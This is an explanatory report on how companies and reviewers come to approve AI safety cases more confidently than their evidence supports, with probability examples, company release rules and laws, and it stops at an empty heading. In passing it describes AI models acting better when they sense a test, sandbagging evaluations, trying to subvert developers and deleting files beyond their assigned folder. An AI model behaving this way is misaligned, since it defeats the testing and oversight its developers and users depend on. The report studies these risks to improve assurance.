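# How organisations come to endorse safety cases beyond the supporting evidence

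## What a safety case is and what it means to go beyond its evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the practice. Organisations use a safety case to make a decision, usually whether to build, release or license something. An organisation endorses a safety case beyond its evidence when it approves or states the safety conclusion more confidently or more broadly than the available evidence supports.

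*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case has to argue that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A checklist of good practice, by contrast, records what a developer did. A safety case also differs from a safety framework, the company-wide policy in which a developer sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory). To make a safety case, a developer that has shown it followed its framework must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release. The system counts as unsafe until the developer's argument is convincing.

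### The parts of a safety case

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, such as that a model cannot perform a certain harmful task. Evidence consists of artefacts that establish facts, such as test results or simulations. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

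Suppose a company tests whether a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, ever deletes files outside the folder that its user assigned to it. The test logs are the company's evidence for the claim that the agent stays inside its folder when customers use it. To get from the evidence to the claim, the company needs reasons to think that the test tasks resemble customers' tasks, that the logs would have recorded a deletion, and that the agent does not behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Authors sometimes leave these reasons out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

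Every case also needs a period of validity and a setting, which covers who can use the model, by what route, and with which safeguards running. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case in which anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. In this case, unacceptable risk means an annual chance of at least 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools) and for a set amount of further training. Once the model improves by more than this, the developer has to prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to state how confident it is in each claim.

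Their sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, had earlier listed total inability first among four categories of argument for the safety of advanced AI. The argument suits weak models. For models with significantly more dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue instead that safeguards work, or that the system will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

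An inability argument depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, or it may have had poor prompts, too few attempts or the wrong tools, and the score is the same either way. Companies recognise this problem in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of those policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes evaluations designed to elicit a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

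A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. If the coding agent can delete files through a second program that the logs do not cover, that is a defeater for the evidence. A note by the agent that a task looks like a test is a defeater for the step from its behaviour in the test to its behaviour in ordinary use. Authors can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies. Otherwise they have to keep it stated in the safety case and lower their stated confidence.

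### From nuclear plants to AI companies

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, energy, petrochemical and transport companies had shown safety mainly by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not lead developers to assess their systems as a whole. The safety case spread as the alternative, later reaching defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. They also report the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. Safety engineers call this failure "paper safety", meaning a document that somebody writes to confirm a conclusion already reached.

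Safety cases came to AI through a handful of papers, government researchers and people who changed jobs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests AI models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Anthropic used the institute's definition, called its own first texts sketches, and said a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme after leading a team at the UK institute, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them.

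In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use, and another to advance to public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that all of them together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

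Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI literature treats a finished model as safe to release because its developer cannot find problems with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of years of engineering decisions, not because test planes have stayed in the air. They acknowledge that later work on AI discusses the earlier stages of development, but in little detail. If they are right, safety conclusions about AI models depend unusually heavily on testing, so it matters a great deal how much a test result can show.

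### Who writes, reviews, decides and oversees

The developer normally writes the safety case. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, uses it to approve or reject the work. Sign-off is a named person or body's recorded decision to accept the case's conclusion and let the work proceed. Buhl and colleagues note that one body sometimes both reviews and decides. Lee and colleagues also include oversight organisations, which would keep the approved versions and track the changes between them.

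OpenAI's guidelines assign these roles in some detail. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the training run. An internal oversight body can read it, and auditors get enough access to check it. In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

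A conclusion can become broader at any of these handovers without anyone inventing a result. The coding agent's case may read "no deletions outside the folder in 300 test tasks". The reviewer may summarise this as "no evidence of unsafe deletion", and the executive who signs may then tell customers that the agent is safe.

### Four ways a conclusion can exceed its evidence

Suppose those 300 tasks were independent of one another and typical of real use. If the agent fails each task with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. Passing all 300 therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of trials without a failure. At a rate of 1%, a million uses would still produce about 10,000 failures.

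| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean trials | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |

The 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. But "the agent does not do this" goes beyond what the test shows, since an agent that would do it once in a thousand uses would still pass about three times in four. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean trials. Showing that a system meets the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, 1 in 10 million per year, would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Nobody can show that by counting events, so the safety case has to rest mostly on argument.

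A claim may also be *broader than the test*. The 300 tasks concerned file deletion. They do not show whether the agent leaks passwords, but a summary that calls it "safe for unsupervised coding" covers both. Inability arguments are prone to the same error, because failing to do something with the prompts and tools tried does not prove that a model cannot do it. A claim can also be extended to a new setting without anyone noticing. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, pointed out that OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A safety case for a training run does not justify calling the released product safe.

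Sometimes the claim has the right scope but *the stated confidence is too high*. At 99% confidence, the same 300 trials support a ceiling of about 1.5%, so a company that wants more certainty from the same data has to accept a higher ceiling. The assumption that the trials are independent matters even more. If the testers ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent tends to pass or fail a given task every time, the evidence is closer to 30 trials, and the ceiling at 95% confidence rises to nearly 10%. Anthropic describes the ideal conclusion of a safety case as a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Such a bound can be wrong, but a reviewer can check it, whereas a claim of "low risk" is hard to check.

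A safety case can also mislead when all its figures are correct, if its writers left out doubts they knew of. Suppose an engineer noticed that the agent remarked in forty of the logs that it was probably being tested, and the final document does not mention it. Readers then cannot tell that there is reason to doubt whether the test results apply to ordinary use. OpenAI's written dissent directly addresses this kind of omission, but its usefulness depends on whether the dissenter gets to see the forty logs.

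Finally, *evidence goes out of date*. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI products run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice, so results from the old version no longer describe the system in use. Results can also stop applying when an unchanged model is put to a new use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. The existing tests were inadequate for this new kind of use, but the failures alone do not establish whether staff had already endorsed conclusions that went beyond those tests.

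### Accepted risk, honest error and lying

An executive might write: "The agent may delete files outside its folder in up to one use in a hundred. Customers have backups, the product is valuable, and we will release it." The decision may be reckless, but the executive has not overstated how safe the agent is. Calling something "safe enough" always involves some judgement about which risks are worth taking. The executive would be overstating the evidence if they recorded the decision as a finding that the agent does not delete files outside its folder. A rough check is to ask whether the estimate of the risk would change if the product were worth less. It should not, because a product's value can justify taking a risk but does not reduce it.

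In an honest error, the conclusion fitted the evidence that people had or could reasonably have obtained, but that evidence was misleading. For example, the logging software might have had a fault that nobody had reason to suspect. If an engineer had reported the fault the week before sign-off, this would instead count as leaving out a known doubt. The two can look identical from outside, and often only dated internal records can distinguish them.

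People can endorse a safety case beyond its evidence without lying, because lying requires believing the statement false or at least meaning to deceive. A manager may sincerely think that 300 clean trials prove the agent harmless. An investigator can show overstatement by comparing what the speaker said with the evidence available at the time. Some overstatements are also lies, but showing that requires evidence about what the speaker believed.

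The outcome cannot replace that comparison. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, and the company announces after 300 clean trials that it never deletes files outside its folder. If customers then use it 200 times, the chance that nothing goes wrong is about 82%. The announcement will probably look sound, even though the trials did not support it. Conversely, a careful company that requires 95% confidence can still be wrong, and over many decisions some of its well-supported approvals will end badly. Decisions to hold a model back, such as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, are even harder to judge by results, because a model that the public never uses has no record of failures in public use.

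## Company rules on who decides that a model is safe

The outcome of a decision is a poor guide to whether it was sound, so an investigator might begin with the rules for making it. The large AI companies publish policies that state who may approve a release and what standard they must apply. These policies are good evidence of who holds authority and how much doubt the company allows, but weak evidence of how people act, because a committee can complete every step of a written procedure whether it studies the case for a month or an hour. Allegations that companies broke their rules have to rest on testimony and internal records.

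### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A second document, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to satisfy new laws, described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

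OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies.

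A Safeguards Report covers the protections that the release needs. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the information. Together the two reports serve much of the purpose of a safety case. The Safety Advisory Group reads them, then either recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. OpenAI wants any further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

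The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes every final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The chief executive can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who settles any decision the group itself has to make. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them and can demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision.

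The people who decide on a release therefore appoint the people who advise on it, and they also run the business that sells the product. The board committee is the only body in the chain with authority over management, and it depends largely on management for its information. Outside experts take part at the company's discretion. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek an independent opinion, and OpenAI arranges outside testing when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari found in November 2026 that much of the industry's testing still took place inside the companies developing the models, although OpenAI had by then agreed to host outside assessors.

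A chief executive can overrule the group without going beyond the evidence, because the framework allows for accepting a risk openly. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and an employee can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An investigator with those records could compare the group's advice, the chief executive's decision and what the company told the public, but outsiders rarely have the documents.

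### Who decides at the other companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. Under the May 2025 edition, staff wrote a capability report and, where necessary, a safeguards report, and collected comments from inside and sometimes outside the company. The two executives then decided together. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to send their decision and the papers behind it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can choose a majority of the board and whose members hold no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust is more independent of the product than anyone in OpenAI's executive chain, but for any single release it only received the papers, and its main influence is through choosing directors.

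Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 2026, is a thorough rewrite. Anthropic now assesses its models and safeguards together in periodic risk reports, where it gives its overall view of the danger. One report can cover several models, which lets reviewers look at risks that build up across releases. The written assessment is also less closely tied to the decision to release any particular model.

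The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that might review a model: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google compliance council for trust and safety. When a model reached one of the company's capability thresholds, developers had to write a safety case, and general release could follow only after the appropriate council found the case adequate. On paper, this gives a council more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because release requires the council's approval. But all three councils are corporate bodies, and the framework did not specify which of them handles which decision or what happens when members disagree.

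Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left the decision to senior leaders after a central review. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe and to withhold one that would give significant help towards it. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 set numerical limits. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

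### What the standards of proof leave open

| Company and edition | Standard for going ahead | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How small the remaining risk must be |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The capability threshold is "sufficiently far away", or the required safeguards are in place | How much distance is enough |
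| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A council finds the safety case "adequate" | What makes a case adequate |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model gives no significant help towards a catastrophe | How much help is significant |
| xAI, August 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Whether the test questions resemble real attempts |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely that harm may be. Two members of the Safety Advisory Group could therefore agree that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of such harm and still disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, without either misreading the rule. In the illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, a reviewer could compare an estimate with the limit of 1 in 10 million a year.

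OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "stronger requirements" for safeguards. For each safeguard, staff must now choose a measure of how well it works and a level it must reach, which gives reviewers something to check. Suggested measures include how quickly the company closes a known loophole and how often monitors catch a model that testers have trained to misbehave. But the company chooses the levels for each release, and nobody has shown how to convert a set of passed safeguard tests into a probability of catastrophe.

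Leaving the number out makes any safety claim hard to refute, but it is defensible because the evidence cannot support a figure such as 1 in 10 million, and a company that had to state one would be tempted to invent it. xAI's limits illustrate a related problem. A refusal rate is easy to measure, but a determined attacker can ask the same question in twenty ways. If a model answered 4% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the attacker would get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. A model could meet the limit comfortably and still give real help to a patient attacker, so the limit encourages confident claims about the wrong quantity.

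OpenAI also asks for an argument that safeguards address "all plausible known vectors" of harm, meaning the routes by which a model could cause it. The word "known" makes the task manageable, because unknown routes can't be listed. But it also means a reviewer can correctly find the standard met even if the model hasn't been shown to be safe to release.

OpenAI also treats test scores unevenly. It regards the result of any single elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better methods. Yet if the automated tests stay below their preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold and recommend no further action. The group can ask for more evidence, and it is supposed to use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", but it does not have to explain why it accepted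 a lower bound as sufficient.

The newer legal document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds a useful requirement that the company write down why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. In safety-case terms, the company has to name some defeaters in advance. For example, a justification might depend on attackers having no easy way to remove a model's refusals. If someone then published one, the people who approved the release could no longer treat their conclusion as current.

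### When safeguards depend on competitors

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

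The reasoning rests on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a yearly chance of 4 in 1,000 that someone carries out a biological attack, and a weakly protected OpenAI model raises it to 4.1 in 1,000. Stronger safeguards at OpenAI could then prevent only a small part of the risk. But a release can add little risk without the model being safe. If the rival withdrew its model, attackers might turn to OpenAI's, which could then account for most of the risk even though it had not changed. A developer making an honest safety case would list the rival's conduct among the conditions on which the conclusion depends.

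The requirement to announce a change is a real check, because outsiders could then ask for the evidence. The requirement to be more protective than the rival is weaker, since the rival may have almost no protection. The Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors in its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards suffice, which includes the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have released. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this step, so the group could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without anyone announcing a change of policy.

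OpenAI judges the adequacy of its safeguards partly against a changing market, but its threshold for biological weapons uses a fixed baseline. To reach High, a model must give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The arrival of other capable models therefore cannot make a new one count as less capable.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind stated a broader condition, saying that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued that some measures bring society little benefit unless everyone applies them. This argument is plausible for protecting a model from theft, since thieves can target the least guarded company, but it is less persuasive when no rival can match the model's abilities.

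Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic weakened this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change removed a protection, but it could make the company either more or less honest about risk. A firm pledge gives everyone at the company a reason to find the safeguards adequate, because admitting otherwise would stop its main project. The looser rule lets leaders admit the weakness and proceed, so they may take more risk but describe it more candidly.

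Both companies have since argued that unequal rules put cautious companies at a disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause in training in the autumn of 2026 hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It wants shared standards that would require companies to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company had at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not. These statements from interested parties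 and one critic make it credible that safety decisions come under commercial pressure, but they do not show that the pressure changed any particular conclusion.

### Treating a model as dangerous when tests cannot rule it out

A company usually applies stronger safeguards once it has evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A precautionary designation reverses the burden of proof, so the company applies them unless it has good evidence that the model has not crossed the threshold. This matters most when tests are inconclusive, which is also when an inability argument is most likely to go beyond its evidence.

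In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High and switched on the matching safeguards. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December, the company was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk and was making its models better at defensive cybersecurity work, Bloomberg reported (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it designated High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

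In both releases, the company avoided having to claim that the model was incapable, but it still had to claim that its safeguards were good enough. A precautionary designation therefore makes the safety case depend on the claim about safeguards, which can go beyond the evidence as easily as a claim about capability. If a model has clearly crossed a threshold, calling the designation precautionary also makes the model sound less dangerous than the tests suggest.

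The practice is also optional. OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold "out of an abundance of caution", but it gives this as an example of a safety margin and does not promise to do it every time. The Preparedness Framework is firmer about models that may be *sandbagging*, meaning deliberately underperforming in tests. For these, OpenAI proposes either to find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

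Treating a model as Critical disrupts development much more than treating it as High. For a High model, OpenAI has to add safeguards that it already knows how to specify, but for a Critical one, the 2025 framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company responded as it had to biology a year earlier. OpenAI tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. But it called the assessment preliminary and said it had not classified the model as Critical.

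This was a serious precaution, but narrower than a halt to all development. Either could be a response to "we cannot rule it out", and the written rules do not specify which is required. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI did designate the model Critical, shortly before beginning a limited release. When crossing a threshold has a severe consequence, leaders have a motive to delay the formal finding, even if they are acting on the concern in the meantime. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether that motive played any part.

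### Safety cases for training and reviews at each stage

The frameworks of 2025 concentrated on release. By September 2026 OpenAI believed that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. The documents would cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it in a sealed environment, and monitoring it as it runs. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still implementing the recommendations internally when it published them, and expected them to change.

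The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist review the run, and any one of them can stop it. At the release stage, by contrast, the chief executive can proceed against the advice of the whole Safety Advisory Group. Three vetoes make it harder to approve a weak case, because one unconvinced reviewer can block it. They are less useful if all three reviewers rely on the same summary, or if each assumes that the others have checked the details. Two of the three are also responsible for the research that a veto would interrupt.

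Some of OpenAI's rules remove the need for anyone to decide under pressure. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company also wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. The senior leader responsible for a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews, as 卜 describes. This could reward careful work, but it could also make leaders reluctant to report incidents that reflect badly on them. The effect depends on whether leaders are marked down for having a problem or for concealing it.

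In its November account of its safety reviews, OpenAI says it uses different protections in research, internal use and public release. During research it relies on containment, because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour, and it runs frontier training without live internet access. Once employees use the model for practical work, the model can reach more of the internet, the company's messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring.

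A good argument for one stage may therefore be worthless at the next. The claim that "the model cannot reach the internet" could justify months of research but would be false on the first day of internal use. Separate reviews force somebody to notice this, but they also create the risk that a reviewer may take an earlier approval as evidence that the model is safe in general, when the earlier review concerned a sealed environment.

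The November text is less definite than the 2025 framework about who carries out the reviews. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group has a part in every release covered. In the November text, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. The looser wording may only reflect that three stages produce more decisions, many of them minor. Read literally, though, it allows some models to advance without the group's involvement, and OpenAI did not say which ones.

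### What the law requires of the decision

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to regulating the decision itself. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in full, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A signatory must set criteria in advance for when a severe risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges that the risks meet those criteria. It must report its justification to the EU's AI Office. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

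The company still writes the criteria. To comply with the Code, OpenAI uses tiers of dangerous ability that closely follow its own thresholds. It describes the tiers for some risks, including most loss-of-control risks, as exploratory. It assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. If OpenAI later has reason to believe that the basis for accepting a risk has materially weakened, it must reassess the model and update its report as appropriate. It also considers every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating, with some exceptions, such as when it plans to release a stronger model within a month. The Code therefore directly addresses evidence that goes out of date, but the company makes the first judgement about whether it has.

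California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must describe how they assess the risk of catastrophe, how they review those assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how they use outside assessors. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or require an independent audit. OpenAI uses one document for both jurisdictions and counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe. That threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in its Preparedness Framework, so a conclusion that holds under one definition may not hold under the other.

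The Californian law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that a few hundred clean tests prove a model harmless meets the good-faith condition, but a court could still find the belief unreasonable given the evidence available at the time. To decide that, the court would need the test results, the internal advice and the dates on which each person saw them.

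## Theories of how approval outruns evidence

Company rules leave room to approve a weak safety case, but this does not explain why careful people would do so. Several theories could explain it, some based on simple probability and others on studies of accidents or economic models of competition. Each shows that overstatement would follow from certain assumptions, but these may not hold at a particular company, so it helps to consider what evidence would count against each theory.

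### Testing until the model passes

Suppose a company's staff think there is a 20% chance that a new model is unsafe. They have a test that a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 800 would be safe, and 760 of those would pass. The other 200 would be unsafe, and 100 of those would pass. One pass therefore lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 100/860, or about 12%.

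Now suppose the team can try up to three times and stops at the first pass. The attempts are independent, and nobody fixes anything dangerous between them. Almost every safe model passes, because the probability that it fails all three attempts is 0.05³. An unsafe model passes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. About 800 safe models and 175 unsafe ones now pass, so someone who learns only that a model passed should put the chance that it is unsafe at 175/975, or about 18%, barely below the 20% chance before testing. Someone who wrongly assumes the team made only one attempt will put it at 12%.

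The team that ran the tests knows more than either of them. About 27 of the 1,000 models would fail twice and then pass, and 25 of those would be unsafe.

| What happened | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| It passed on the first attempt | 12% |
| It failed once, then passed | 57% |
| It failed twice, then passed | 93% |
| It passed within three attempts, and nobody reported how many it took | 18% |

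In every row, the team could truthfully write that the model passed the test.

Honest people can end up repeating a test until it passes, because each retry seems to have a good reason. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this "double dipping" and describe two instances on Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people. The cement for the well was unstable in three laboratory tests, and staff blamed the tests. Later the crew checked the cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure rose again, which should have counted as a failure, but they attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of, repeated the check on a different pipe, and accepted that result.

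Retesting is reasonable when the team has repaired the model or found a real fault in the test. It also does less harm when results are consistent, because a model that fails once will fail every time. The theory applies mainly to noisy tests whose failures go unreported. A log of every attempt, with the number of attempts fixed in advance, would be good evidence against the theory. In capability testing, repetition can make a conclusion more cautious. If testers run a dangerous task many times and report the model's best performance, each extra attempt is another chance to detect a dangerous capability.

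### Long arguments

A safety case can be weaker than it looks even when every test was fair. Suppose it depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A reviewer who takes the claims one at a time will find each convincing, and may approve the case without noticing that it has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim.

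Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a small part of an inability argument about cyberattacks, with seven components. They calculated that a developer must be about 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the whole. They doubt that developers could be that sure of judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case would have many more than seven components.

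These figures depend on how the claims relate to one another. If the ten claims all rest on a single fact, they are true or false together, and the chance that all are true stays at 95%. If nobody knows how they relate, a cautious reviewer can add up the ten doubts of 5%, which gives a chance of at most 50% that at least one claim is false. Barrett and colleagues tried both multiplying the probabilities and adding the doubts, and the two methods required nearly the same confidence in each component.

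The 60% is also confidence in the argument. The model may be safe even if one of the claims is false, but then the developer has reached the right conclusion without adequate support. A developer can do better by offering separate arguments for the same conclusion. Two independent arguments that are each 60% likely to hold give an 84% chance that at least one does. But if both assume that the model did not deliberately underperform in its tests, both fail if that assumption is false. To apply this theory to a real case, an investigator would have to find out which claims share assumptions, as well as how many claims there are.

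### Layers of sign-off

Companies often respond to doubts about a safety case by adding reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses half of the serious flaws. Three reviewers working independently would all miss 12.5% of them (0.5³). If the second and third copy the first, all three miss 50%. If each of those two copies half the time and otherwise reviews independently, all three miss about 28%.

An executive who sees three signatures cannot tell from them whether three reviewers checked the case independently or one checked it and the other two copied the approval, but the difference matters. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the case contained a serious flaw, and that a reviewer who checks it misses such a flaw half the time and never rejects a sound case. The chance of a flaw falls to about 3% after three independent approvals, but only to about 11% after one real review and two copies.

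Rae and Alexander found copying of this kind behind the battery failures on two Boeing 787 aircraft in January 2013. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a nail into one cell in a single documented test and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the system around the battery, used GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing used Thales's analysis. Inspectors from the US aviation regulator then reviewed the batteries knowing that three companies had already found them safe. Both failures happened within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, far sooner than the safety assessment implied.

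Relying on someone else's review is often sensible, since few people can check both battery chemistry and aircraft wiring. It becomes a problem when the final approver counts a review that relied on another as a separate check. A company could test for this by planting known flaws in a draft safety case. If each of three reviewers misses half the flaws, but only about one in eight gets past all three, the reviewers are working independently and this theory does not apply to them.

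### Safety work that cannot change anyone's mind

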